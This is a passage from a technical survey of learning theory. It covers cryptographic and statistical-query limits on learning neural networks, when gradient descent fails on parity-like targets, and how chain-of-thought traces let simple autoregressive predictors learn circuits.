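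Chen and colleagues' hard function comes from a variant of learning with errors (LWE). Each LWE equation multiplies the numbers in a secret list $s$ by known coefficients and gives their sum modulo $q$, with a small random error added. If $s$ is (3, 5) and $q$ is 17, the coefficients (2, 7) give 6 + 35 = 41, which is 7 modulo 17, and an error of 1 changes this to 8. The task is to recover $s$ or to distinguish the equations from random ones. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would find $s$ quickly, just as it can find the hidden subset in a parity problem.

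The variant, learning with rounding, rounds each result to a coarser scale instead of adding a random error, so the labels are an exact function of the inputs. Chen and colleagues assume that no algorithm solves this problem in quasipolynomial time when $q$ is polynomial in the length of $s$.

### One hidden layer with a little noise

*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) reduced the number of hidden layers needed for hardness to one by allowing a small amount of Gaussian noise in the labels. The inputs are again Gaussian. The target is a triangle wave that varies only along one hidden direction $w$. To a learner that doesn't know $w$, the labels look almost unrelated to the inputs.

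With $d$ inputs, the wave goes through about $2\sqrt d$ periods when $w \cdot x$ increases by 1, which is 200 periods for $d = 10{,}000$. For almost all inputs, $w \cdot x$ is between −5 and 5, so the network has to reproduce about 2,000 periods. It needs one ReLU unit for each bend, or about 4,000 in total.

The proof uses a continuous form of LWE, in which each Gaussian input $x$ comes with the fractional part of $2\sqrt d\,(w \cdot x)$ plus a small error. Applying the triangle wave to this number gives the network's label with a small error. Li and colleagues show that adding extra Gaussian noise makes the total error almost indistinguishable from Gaussian noise. A learner that predicted the labels even slightly better than always guessing their average would then solve continuous LWE. This would give a quantum algorithm that approximates the length of a lattice's shortest vector to within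 a polynomial factor.

The noise can be smaller than any chosen power of $1/d$, but the theorem does not cover noiseless labels. Li and colleagues point out that some fragile lattice methods learn a related function, a single cosine, when the noise is exponentially small.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

None of these results assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so its refutation leaves them intact. This is how they stood in late 2026:

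| Target | Inputs | Noise | Problem assumed hard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers of majority units (Naor and Reingold) | uniform bits | none | factoring | quantum computers could solve it |
| $n^c$ halfspaces (Klivans and Sherstov) | bits, special distribution | none | shortest lattice vector | open |
| Two hidden ReLU layers (Chen and colleagues) | Gaussian | none | learning with rounding | open |
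| One hidden ReLU layer (Li and colleagues) | Gaussian | small, Gaussian | shortest lattice vector | open |

Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm factors integers in polynomial time, so the first result can apply only to learners on ordinary computers. The lattice problems have faced two serious challenges. One came in April 2024, when Yilei Chen announced an efficient quantum algorithm for LWE. On 18 April he reported an error he could not fix and withdrew the claim, and nobody has convincingly repaired the algorithm.

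In August 2026 Daniel Simon announced an efficient quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which would have led to algorithms for LWE and for finding short lattice vectors. Fernandez (2026) reports in *Beyond LWE* that Daniel Apon found a false lemma within days. Other researchers then proved that the procedure discards too much information to recover the answer. Simon has replied without withdrawing the claim, but Fernandez finds that the reply does not remove the obstacle. The hardness of LWE remains a conjecture, since the failure of one attack doesn't rule out others.

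Superpolynomial-time algorithms for LWE have improved. Lin and Vasudevan (2026), in *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples*, solve LWE in time $2^{O(n/\log\log n)}$ when the errors grow more slowly than any power of $n$, which is still far from polynomial time.

Such improvements matter more for results that assume LWE takes nearly exponential time. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* uses such assumptions to limit how fast a learner can learn functions that depend on only a few of their $N$ input bits. A learner can try every set of $\log N$ relevant bits in time $N^{O(\log N)}$. If no algorithm solves LWE in time $2^{o(n)}$, no learner can reduce that exponent by much more than a factor of $(\log\log N)^2$. The LWE errors in this assumption are of order $\sqrt n$, so Lin and Vasudevan's algorithm does not refute it.

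### Trading examples for time

It would be better to rely only on NP-hardness, but Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showed in 2008 that standard reductions cannot prove improper learning hard this way unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that extends NP, collapses. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Guy Blanc, Caleb Koch and colleagues get around this limitation by limiting the number of examples.

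Their family has one function for each satisfiability formula. An input consists of a formula and a position. If the formula is the one that defines the target function, the label is the bit at that position in an encoding of the formula's first satisfying assignment. Otherwise the label is 0. The encoding is redundant, so most of its bits are enough to recover the whole assignment.

A learner with unlimited time needs only a few examples, because one example with the right formula is enough to identify the function. The learner can then find the assignment by exhaustive search. With a number of examples proportional to $n$, a fast learner can read most of the encoded bits from the labels.

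With a fast learner that needed only on the order of $\log n$ examples, we could solve satisfiability efficiently. Given a formula, we would pick that many random positions and try every combination of labels, of which there are only polynomially many. For each combination, we would run the learner, decode its predictions and check the resulting assignment. If the formula is satisfiable, one combination is correct, so we would find a satisfying assignment. The argument works whatever form the learner's predictor takes.

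The strongest version of the result relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Most of it would still follow from a randomised form of the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which would rule out fast learning from about $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ examples.

### Networks that an algorithm can learn efficiently

Some restricted networks are easy to learn on every input distribution, such as a width-one chain whose units each test a single bit. This chain is equivalent to a decision list with one-bit tests, for which Ronald Rivest gave a simple learning algorithm in 1987. Like Marchand, Golea and Ruján's method, it builds the list one rule at a time and removes the examples that each rule classifies. With $n$ bits there are only $2n$ tests to try, whereas finding the best linear cut is NP-hard. By the earlier formula, about 51,000 examples are enough for 99 per cent accuracy on 100 bits.

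Livni and colleagues show that networks of constant depth with the activation function $z^2$ are also easy to learn. With 100 inputs and one hidden layer, such a network computes a polynomial with at most 5,151 coefficients, and linear programming can find coefficients that fit the labels. With two hidden layers, the maximum rises to about 4.6 million.

For ReLU units, the main recent advance concerns Gaussian inputs and sums of the form

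$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x), \qquad \beta_i \ge 0,$$

where each $w_i$ has length 1. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*, gave the first algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of units $k$ and $1/\varepsilon$, without further conditions on the weights. It works in four steps:

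1. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = z/2 + |z|/2$, the target is a linear function plus a sum of absolute values. The average of $f(x)\,x$ over the examples gives the linear part, which the algorithm subtracts.
2. The algorithm picks a random direction $u$ and estimates the matrix $\sum_i \beta_i |w_i \cdot u|^{2p}\, w_i w_i^\top$ from the examples. The power $2p$ magnifies small differences. If $w_1 \cdot u$ is 0.6 and $w_2 \cdot u$ is 0.5, the first term counts 38 times as much as the second when $2p = 20$ and the coefficients are equal. The matrix's main direction is then close to $w_1$.
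3. Repeating this for many directions gives a list of candidates. The algorithm refines them in rounds and discards those that are far from every $w_i$ or duplicate another candidate.
4. Least squares finds the coefficients of the absolute values.

This method requires positive coefficients because the terms of the matrix can cancel when the signs are mixed. This requirement also rules out Li and colleagues' triangle wave, since a sum of ReLUs with positive coefficients is convex and cannot oscillate. *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026) proves a similar theorem and extends it to labels that no such network fits exactly.

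With mixed signs, the known algorithms are efficient only for a fixed number $k$ of units. *A faster and simpler algorithm for learning shallow networks* (Chen and Narayanan, 2023) achieves a running time of $(d/\varepsilon)^{O(k^2)}$ for $d$ inputs, and *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials* (2023) reduces the exponent to $O(k)$. A learner that can query the output at any input it chooses can learn one hidden layer in polynomial time. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues show that, under the LWE assumption, even such queries do not allow polynomial-time learning of ReLU networks above some constant depth. For random Gaussian examples without noise, Diakonikolas and colleagues list the case of a single hidden layer with mixed signs and no added constants as still open.

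## What gradient descent finds and what it misses

Ordinary training can fail on a problem that another algorithm solves easily. It uses gradient descent to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. At each step, gradient descent calculates the gradient, which lists how much the loss would change per small increase in each weight. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples.

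### The gradient of a parity problem

The standard example of gradient descent failing is parity over a hidden subset of the bits. If we write 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, the parity of the bits in a set $S$ is their product, $\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$, which is −1 when an odd number of them are −1.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks with one hidden layer of $10n$ ReLU units to compute the parity of a random subset of $n$ bits. About $3n/2$ units can represent any such parity, so the networks were large enough. But accuracy fell as $n$ grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing within a reasonable training time.

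The reason is that different parities are uncorrelated. For example, the product of $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_3$ is $x_1x_3$, because $x_2^2 = 1$. This product averages to 0 over all inputs. The product of any two different parities is a parity of at least one bit, which is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half.

Let $p(x)$ be the network's output, $h(x)$ the correct label, and $g_j(x)$ the rate at which the output changes with weight $j$. If the loss is half the squared error, averaged over all inputs, its slope for weight $j$ is

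$$\mathbb{E}[p(x)\,g_j(x)] - \mathbb{E}[h(x)\,g_j(x)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. Only the second term depends on the target $h$. The $2^n$ parities behave like perpendicular axes of length 1, and the averages $\mathbb{E}[h\,g_j]$ are the coordinates of $g_j$ along them. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of these coordinates add up to $\mathbb{E}[g_j^2]$, so their average over all targets is $\mathbb{E}[g_j^2]/2^n$. Adding up the weights gives

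$$\text{variance of the gradient over the targets} \le \frac{G^2}{2^n}, \qquad G^2 = \sum_j \mathbb{E}[g_j^2].$$

For $n = 30$ bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically about $G/33{,}000$. For $n = 100$ bits, it is about $G/10^{15}$, too small to distinguish from rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. A gradient estimated from $B$ examples has a random error of order $G/\sqrt{B}$, so distinguishing targets takes on the order of $2^n$ examples.

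The bound holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't help. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to families of targets that are only nearly independent of one another.

Local minima, where every small change to the weights makes the loss worse, don't cause the difficulty. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies the parity of $n$ bits in a tree-shaped network of tensors and proves that there are no bad local minima of minimum norm. A path of decreasing loss always exists, but from some points every such path is of order at least $n/2$, so a step of size $s$ lowers the loss by only about $s^{n/2}$. With 30 bits and a step of 0.1, that is $10^{-15}$.

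The variance bound is an average over all possible targets, so a particular parity can still be easy to learn. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) shows that SGD can learn the parity of all $n$ bits if the first-layer weights start at random values of +1 and −1. With this initialization, 20 bits and ReLU units without biases, the target changes the gradient for each output weight by 0.093, compared with about 0.0003 when the parity depends on only ten of the bits. Adding enough Gaussian noise to the starting weights prevents SGD from learning the full parity.

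### Gaussian elimination and statistical queries

Gaussian elimination finds the hidden subset easily when the labels are exact. With bits written as 0 and 1 again, let $s_i$ be 1 if bit $i$ counts and 0 if it doesn't. Every example then gives a linear equation modulo 2. If 110 has label 1, 011 has label 0 and 010 has label 1, then $s_1 + s_2 = 1$, $s_2 + s_3 = 0$ and $s_2 = 1$, so the relevant bits are the second and third. Slightly more than $n$ random examples are usually enough, and solving the equations takes about $n^3$ steps, or 27,000 for 30 bits.

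This works because the algorithm combines individual examples exactly. If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, the sum of 30 equations is correct only 50.06 per cent of the time.

In Michael Kearns's statistical query model, the learner never sees individual examples. It chooses a function $q(x, y)$ of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives its average to within a tolerance $\tau$. Since $y$ is +1 or −1, every query can be written as $a(x) + y\,b(x)$. The average of $a(x)$ is the same for all targets, and the average of $y\,b(x)$ is the correlation between $b$ and the target. Over all parities, the squares of these correlations add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\tau^2$ parities can have a correlation larger than $\tau$ in absolute value. For all the others, the average of $a(x)$ is an acceptable answer, so that answer rules out at most $1/\tau^2$ candidates.

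If the target is the parity of $k$ bits out of $n$, there are $\binom{n}{k}$ candidates, and the learner needs about $\tau^2\binom{n}{k}$ queries of tolerance $\tau$. For fixed $k$ and $\tau$, this number grows like $n^k$. With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.1, the learner needs about 1,600 queries if three bits are relevant and 170 billion if ten are, although 50 examples usually determine which ten.

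The statistical query dimension of a family of functions is the largest number of nearly uncorrelated functions in it. According to the survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), this dimension is $2^n$ for parities on $n$ bits and at least $n^{c\log n}$, for some constant $c$, for decision trees with $n$ nodes. The bound for decision trees holds because they can compute parities of about $\log n$ bits, and there are $n^{c\log n}$ such parities.

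A learner can tolerate noise without being limited to statistical queries. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for noisy parities whose relevant bits are all among the first $O(\log n \log\log n)$, a family that no statistical-query algorithm can learn efficiently. But when the $k$ relevant bits can be anywhere, no known algorithm learns noisy parities in time $n^{o(k)}$, according to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025).

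An exact gradient is a list of averages, so gradient descent with slightly inaccurate gradients is a statistical query algorithm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that statistical query lower bounds still don't automatically apply to every form of SGD. The bounds can also greatly overestimate how hard a function is to learn. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) discusses a family of $d$ functions for which they predict a sample size polynomial in $d$, while SGD on a sparsely connected two-layer network needs only $O(\log d)$ steps.

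Reusing examples also changes what SGD can do. Many lower bounds cover only correlational queries, which estimate the average of the label times a function of the input. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) points out that a second step on the same example applies a nonlinear function to its label, which correlational queries do not allow.

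### Ordinary training near the limit

Standard training does learn parities with few relevant bits, and the number of steps it needs grows roughly in line with the lower bound. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits with 2, 3 or 4 relevant bits. They used 15 network designs, three kinds of random starting weights, three loss functions, and batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples. For every combination, some learning rate (the size of the steps) gave a perfect score on 8,192 test strings within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Small transformers and networks with only $k$ hidden units also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16.

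In most runs, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then rose abruptly. None of a million runs succeeded almost at once, as some would have if SGD were searching at random for the right bits. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights, not on which examples SGD drew.

A single ReLU unit shows what happens during the plateau. Suppose its weights all start at 1 and the loss is minus the label times the output. The slope for weight $i$ is then minus the average of $\chi_S(x)\,x_i$ over all inputs, with inputs where $\sum_j x_j < 0$ contributing zero. If bit $i$ is relevant, multiplying by $x_i$ cancels that bit in $\chi_S(x)$ and leaves a parity of $k-1$ bits. If it's irrelevant, the result is a parity of $k+1$ bits, which correlates less with whether the sum is positive. With 31 bits, four of them relevant, the slope has magnitude 0.0025 for each relevant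 bit and 0.00028 for each irrelevant bit.

Each step therefore changes the relevant weights more than the others, though the loss barely moves at first. Barak and colleagues call this difference a "Fourier gap" and use it to prove that SGD learns the parity of $k$ bits with a width of order $2^k$, up to factors polynomial in $k$, and batches of order $n^k \log n$. Their theorem requires special starting weights and much larger batches than the experiments used. The number of steps in the experiments also grew faster than the fitted power law once the inputs were long enough.

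When SGD reused a limited set of examples, networks sometimes fitted all the training labels long before they could label new strings correctly. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of examples from about $n^{k+1}$ to $n^{k-1}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 bits and $k = 3$, the number falls from 100 million to 10,000. Each example provides a slope for each of a unit's $n$ weights, so the total is about $n^k$ queries, which matches the lower bound.

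Their network uses the activation function $z^k$. For two relevant bits, four units are enough, since

$$(x_1+x_2)^2 + (-x_1-x_2)^2 - (x_1-x_2)^2 - (-x_1+x_2)^2 = 8x_1x_2.$$

Training starts with random weights of +1 and −1 and uses only the sign of each gradient component, ignoring components below a threshold. Each step also shrinks all weights a little, so irrelevant weights fade away while the gradient maintains the relevant ones. The method requires knowing $k$, because the choice of activation function depends on it.

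### Staircases and leaps

How long SGD takes depends on more than the number of relevant variables. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, proved this for functions such as these two:

$$z_1z_2z_3z_4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4.$$

Here $z_1, \ldots, z_4$ are four unknown bits among $n$, each equal to +1 or −1. Any method that only fits a weighted sum of fixed features needs on the order of $n^4$ samples or features to learn either function. SGD on a wide network with one hidden layer, however, can learn the sum from a number of examples proportional to $n$, but not the single product.

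To see why, take a hidden unit $\sigma(u \cdot z)$ with a smooth activation function. Early in training, the weight $u_i$ changes at a rate proportional to the average of $h(z)\,\sigma'(u \cdot z)\,z_i$, where $h$ is the target and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the activation function. At first all the weights are close to 0. The main term in each weight's rate of change, leaving out constants, is:

| Weight | Target is the sum | Target is the single product |
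|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 1 | $u_2u_3u_4$ |
| $u_2$ | $u_1$ | $u_1u_3u_4$ |
| $u_3$ | $u_1u_2$ | $u_1u_2u_4$ |
| $u_4$ | $u_1u_2u_3$ | $u_1u_2u_3$ |

For the sum, $u_1$ starts to grow immediately. Once it is large enough, $u_2$ grows too, followed by $u_3$ and $u_4$. For the single product, each weight can grow only if the other three are already large. Random starting weights are of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so with 100 bits the product of three of them is about 1/1,000.

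A function has the merged-staircase property if the products of variables in it can be ordered so that each one adds at most one new variable. Abbe and colleagues proved that SGD needs this property to learn from $O(n)$ examples in their setting, and that the property is almost always enough. One exception is $z_1 + z_2 + z_1z_3 + z_2z_4$. Swapping $z_1$ with $z_2$ and $z_3$ with $z_4$ leaves this function unchanged, and the resulting symmetry between the weights prevents the network from learning which variables are multiplied together.

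*SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), by the same three researchers, replaces this yes-or-no property with a number called the leap. A function's leap is the largest number of new variables that any product adds, with the products ordered to make that number as small as possible. The sum above has leap 1, the single product has leap 4, and $z_1 + z_1z_2z_3$ has leap 2. The researchers conjecture that SGD needs about $n^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$ steps for leap $L$. With $n = 100$ bits, that would be about 100 steps for the sum and a million for the product, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

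Adding an intermediate term can make a function much easier to learn. Learning the product of $2k$ variables takes about $n^{2k-1}$ steps, but adding the product of the first $k$ variables to the function reduces this to about $n^{k-1}$ for $k \ge 2$.

Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for certain functions of Gaussian inputs, using networks with one hidden layer and a modified form of SGD that trains the layers separately. They also trained a network with 300 hidden units and 100 input bits on a function whose products had 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables. The error fell in stages, with long plateaus between them, as the network learned the products one after another.

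### Networks built to emulate a learning algorithm

These limits apply to ordinary networks, but not to some specially constructed ones. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that SGD on such a network can emulate any efficient learner, so it can learn parities in polynomial time. The starting weights take polynomial time to compute and don't depend on the hidden subset that defines the parity.

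The network acts as a computer. Some of its weights serve as memory, and an SGD step on a single example records that example in them. The rest of the network contains a circuit for the learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination. The batches have to be small, because averaging over many examples would blur the individual records.

In ordinary training, by contrast, people don't build the algorithm into the network beforehand. Abbe and colleagues exclude emulation from their conjecture about leaps by requiring fully connected layers whose random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Randomising only the first layer would not be enough, since the later layers could still contain the emulator.

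### Functions that only deep networks can compute

Parity is hard for gradient descent to learn, even though a network with one hidden layer can compute it. Functions that only deep networks can compute efficiently may be hard to learn for a different reason, which is that a network's gradient at the start of training may detect them no better than a shallow network does.

*Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) demonstrates this with the Cantor set. The construction starts with an interval and removes its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for $n$ rounds. Points in the remaining intervals are labeled +1 and points in the removed parts −1. A network of width 10 and depth $2n+1$ can classify these points, because each block of layers can fold the two halves of the set on top of each other.

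In the hardest case, all the negative points lie in the parts removed in the last round. Each interval left by the previous round has negative points in its middle third and positive points on both sides, so the two classes have the same average position. With 50 rounds, these intervals have a total length of about two billionths, so a random network probably has no bend inside any of them. Without a bend, the network's output is a straight line on each interval, and the effects of the positive and negative points on the gradient cancel exactly.

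For a network of depth 101 and width 100, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's theorem implies that the gradient at the start is zero with probability at least 99 per cent. SGD still moves the weights because its batches are random, but the loss is flat almost everywhere, so these moves are very unlikely to reach a solution.

In experiments with a two-dimensional version of the set and five rounds, five-layer networks reached almost zero error when the negative points were spread evenly over the rounds. Deeper networks did better than shallow ones. Accuracy fell sharply as more negative points moved to the later rounds. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that gradient-based training of a deep network always fails if shallow networks can hardly do better than guessing.

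*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proves part of this conjecture. If no network with two hidden layers can approximate a target function even slightly better than a trivial predictor, gradient descent cannot learn that function in polynomially many steps, however deep the network being trained. Each entry of the early gradient depends on the correlation between the target and a function that isn't too steep, and a sufficiently wide network with two hidden layers can approximate any such function. If none of these networks correlates with the target, the gradient is nearly zero and the weights hardly change.

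The theorem applies to Telgarsky's sawtooth when its output is turned into a label. For a sawtooth with about $2^{100}$ pieces, a network with ten layers of 100 units can reduce the loss below that of a trivial predictor by at most about one part in 12,000. Gradient descent therefore fails to learn the sawtooth even with a network deep enough to represent it exactly.

The proof treats the number of inputs as fixed, because the width it requires for the shallower network grows exponentially with that number. It also assumes exact gradients and smooth activation functions. It doesn't cover the functions that Eldan and Shamir or Daniely used to separate one hidden layer from two, since networks with one hidden layer seem able to approximate them weakly. It therefore leaves open whether gradient descent can learn those functions accurately.

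### Hierarchical targets learned layer by layer

If simple features predict a target even slightly, that can be enough for a deep network to learn the rest of it. In Random Hierarchy Models, a class label generates a short string of symbols, each symbol generates another short string, and so on down to the input. Several strings can stand for the same symbol. Ren, Dandi and Lee (2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, can learn these models efficiently from inputs and labels alone.

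Training proceeds one layer at a time. Strings that stand for the same symbol have the same statistical relationship to the label, so the first layer can learn to group them. Its output is then the input to a hierarchy with one fewer level, and the next layer can do the same. The proof requires that the label gives a clear enough signal at each level and that the relevant features are at least weakly identifiable. The Cantor set with all its negative points in the last round fails the first requirement because the early layers receive no signal.

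*The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) analyses hierarchical functions of many Gaussian inputs. According to *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (2026), it shows that deep networks trained by gradient descent can learn these functions from far fewer examples than any shallow model. The later paper calculates each layer directly instead of using gradient descent, which separates whether the data reveal the features from whether training finds them.

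Some of these targets need very deep networks. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) considers data in which each input has many labels, some of them simple functions of the input and others simple functions of simpler labels. It proves that SGD can train a residual network on such data one layer at a time, even if computing the final labels takes polynomially many layers. The simpler labels provide the training signal that the sawtooth lacks.

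*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) builds its target functions from products of variables, as in the staircase functions, but lets each new product combine several earlier ones. For example, a function can contain $x_1x_2$, $x_3x_4$ and then $x_1x_2x_3x_4$. Each round of combining can double the number of variables in a product, so about $\log_2 n$ rounds are enough to include all $n$ variables.

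Training one layer at a time makes proofs easier, but it can be less effective than training all layers together. Barak and colleagues reached almost perfect accuracy on parity by training all layers of a deep network with polynomial activation functions together, whereas training them one after another did no better than guessing.

### Transformers and parity

Transformers also show a gap between the weights that exist and the weights that training finds. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak set a transformer's weights by hand so that it computes the parity of a bit string of any length. It uses two layers:

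1. Attention in the first layer gives every token equal weight, which produces $m/n$, where $m$ is the number of ones and $n$ is the length. Each token also receives its position $i$, divided by $n$. The layer's ReLU units then combine these values into $\mathrm{ReLU}(m-i-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(m-i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(m-i+1)$, divided by $n$. The result is $1/n$ at position $m$ and 0 everywhere else.
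2. The second layer compares the average over odd positions with the average over even positions. If the odd average is larger, $m$ is odd. An extra token at position 0 covers strings without any ones.

The two averages differ by only about $1/n^2$, so the output becomes less decisive as the string gets longer. Chiang and Cholak corrected this with layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each token's list of numbers to a fixed spread.

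Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin explained in 2024 why training doesn't usually find such weights. They measured a function's sensitivity, the number of bits whose flip would change the output, averaged over all inputs. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, $n$, because every flip changes it. But in a transformer that spreads its attention over the whole string, one token affects the result by only about $1/n$. The network has to magnify this difference to change the output, through either large weights or layer normalisation.

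The same magnification applies to small errors in the weights. Hahn and Rofin proved that, for long inputs, transformers that compute highly sensitive functions occupy very narrow regions of weight space, where a slight random change ruins the result. Gradient descent is unlikely to reach these regions and tends to find less sensitive functions. Their experiments confirmed that when transformers are trained on parity, the solutions they find become more fragile as the inputs get longer.

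This is consistent with the success of Barak and colleagues' small transformers, whose targets had a sensitivity of at most 4. It also doesn't rule out learning parity on short strings, or learning it when the model writes down intermediate results, since each step then depends on only a few bits.

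## Training on intermediate steps

A learner can often find a complicated function piece by piece if the training examples include intermediate results. Suppose the label is the parity of ten bits out of 100, and each example also lists the running parity after each of the ten. The first running parity equals one of the input bits, so there are 100 candidates for it. Each later one is the XOR of the previous running parity and another input bit, so it also has at most 100 candidates. The learner can find all ten bits by checking at most 1,000 candidates, although there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten bits out of 100.

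A chain of thought consists of the intermediate results a model writes before its answer. A trace is a training example that contains all of these results. An autoregressive model produces one token at a time and adds each token to its input before producing the next.

### A different linear predictor for each step

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) showed that even linear models can carry out any polynomial-time computation in this setting. In Malach's construction, as in Rojas's chain, each step has its own threshold unit. The unit receives the input bits and all earlier outputs, so step $t$ can compute the $t$th unit of any threshold circuit, and $T$ steps can reproduce any circuit of $T$ units. Every polynomial-time computation has a circuit of polynomial size, so a polynomial number of steps is enough.

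If the traces contain the value of every unit, the learner can fit each step separately as a linear classification problem. To keep the chance of a mistake anywhere in the sequence below $\varepsilon$, it fits each of the $T$ steps to an error of $\varepsilon/T$. This is enough because, until the first mistake, every step receives the same input as it would from a correct trace.

Malach defines a function's length complexity as the number of intermediate tokens it needs. Parity needs only about $\log_2 n$, because the units can compute the binary digits of the number of relevant bits that equal 1, as in the three-unit network for seven bits described earlier.

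More powerful predictors need fewer steps but are harder to train. Suppose the target is the parity of all 100 input bits, though the learner doesn't know that every bit counts, and each step can compute the parity of two input bits or earlier results. The trace then has 99 steps, each with fewer than 20,000 candidate pairs. If each step can combine ten values, 11 steps are enough, but each has at least 17 trillion candidate groups. For statistical query methods, the work needed to learn a step grows with the number of candidates.

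### One predictor for every step

Language models use the same weights at every step, so *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies a single predictor applied repeatedly. Reusing the predictor reduces the number of examples needed. A predictor with $d$ weights of $B$ bits each has at most $2^{dB}$ settings, no matter how many steps $T$ it runs for, so the earlier formula for a sufficient number of examples doesn't depend on $T$. With a separate threshold unit for each step, the number of examples has to grow in proportion to $T$.

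Simulating many different units with one predictor is harder. Joshi and colleagues found a way to simulate any threshold circuit with a single threshold unit, but for a circuit with $n$ inputs, $s$ units and $L$ layers, the simulation can take up to $(s+2)^L(n+1)$ steps. With 100 inputs and 100 units in five layers, that is about a trillion steps. They left open whether a better construction exists.

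### How one neuron simulates a circuit

Roey Magen, Nirmit Joshi and Gal Vardi found one in October 2026. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* proves that one threshold unit with $O(ns+s^2)$ weights can simulate any circuit of $s$ units in $O(s^2)$ steps, regardless of the circuit's depth. For the circuit above, their construction takes fewer than 160,000 steps. We can call the reused unit the neuron to distinguish it from the circuit's units.

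Each of the neuron's weights multiplies the token at a fixed distance from the end of the sequence, so one weight always multiplies the latest token and another the token before it. Each time the sequence gains a token, every earlier token moves back one place and a different weight multiplies it.

For example, a neuron with seven weights can compute XOR in two steps. The first step computes $a$, the AND of the two inputs, and the second computes $[x_1 + x_2 - 2a \ge 1]$. The input sequence is $1, 0, x_2, 0, x_1, 0$, and the neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum is at least 0:

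| Places back | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Sequence at step 1 | | 1 | 0 | $x_2$ | 0 | $x_1$ | 0 |
| Sequence at step 2 | 1 | 0 | $x_2$ | 0 | $x_1$ | 0 | $a$ |

The sum is $x_1 + x_2 - 2$ at step 1 and $x_1 + x_2 - 2a - 1$ at step 2. At each step, the weights meant for the other step line up with the zeros between the inputs, so they have no effect.

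Larger circuits also need idle steps. Suppose the neuron computes a circuit's four units at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each unit's value is one place back when the neuron computes the next unit, so the three connections between consecutive units would have to share one weight. If the neuron uses steps 1, 2, 5 and 7 instead, the six gaps between pairs of steps are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so every connection gets its own weight. At the idle steps 3, 4 and 6, a large negative weight lines up with the constant 1 in the input and forces the output to be 0.

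A Golomb ruler is a set of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same gap. It is also a Sidon set, meaning no two pairs have the same sum, because $a + b = c + d$ can be rewritten as $a - c = d - b$. The construction needs distinct sums as well as distinct gaps. An input that starts $p$ places from the end is $p + t - 1$ places back at step $t$, so these sums must differ for each input to have a separate weight for each unit.

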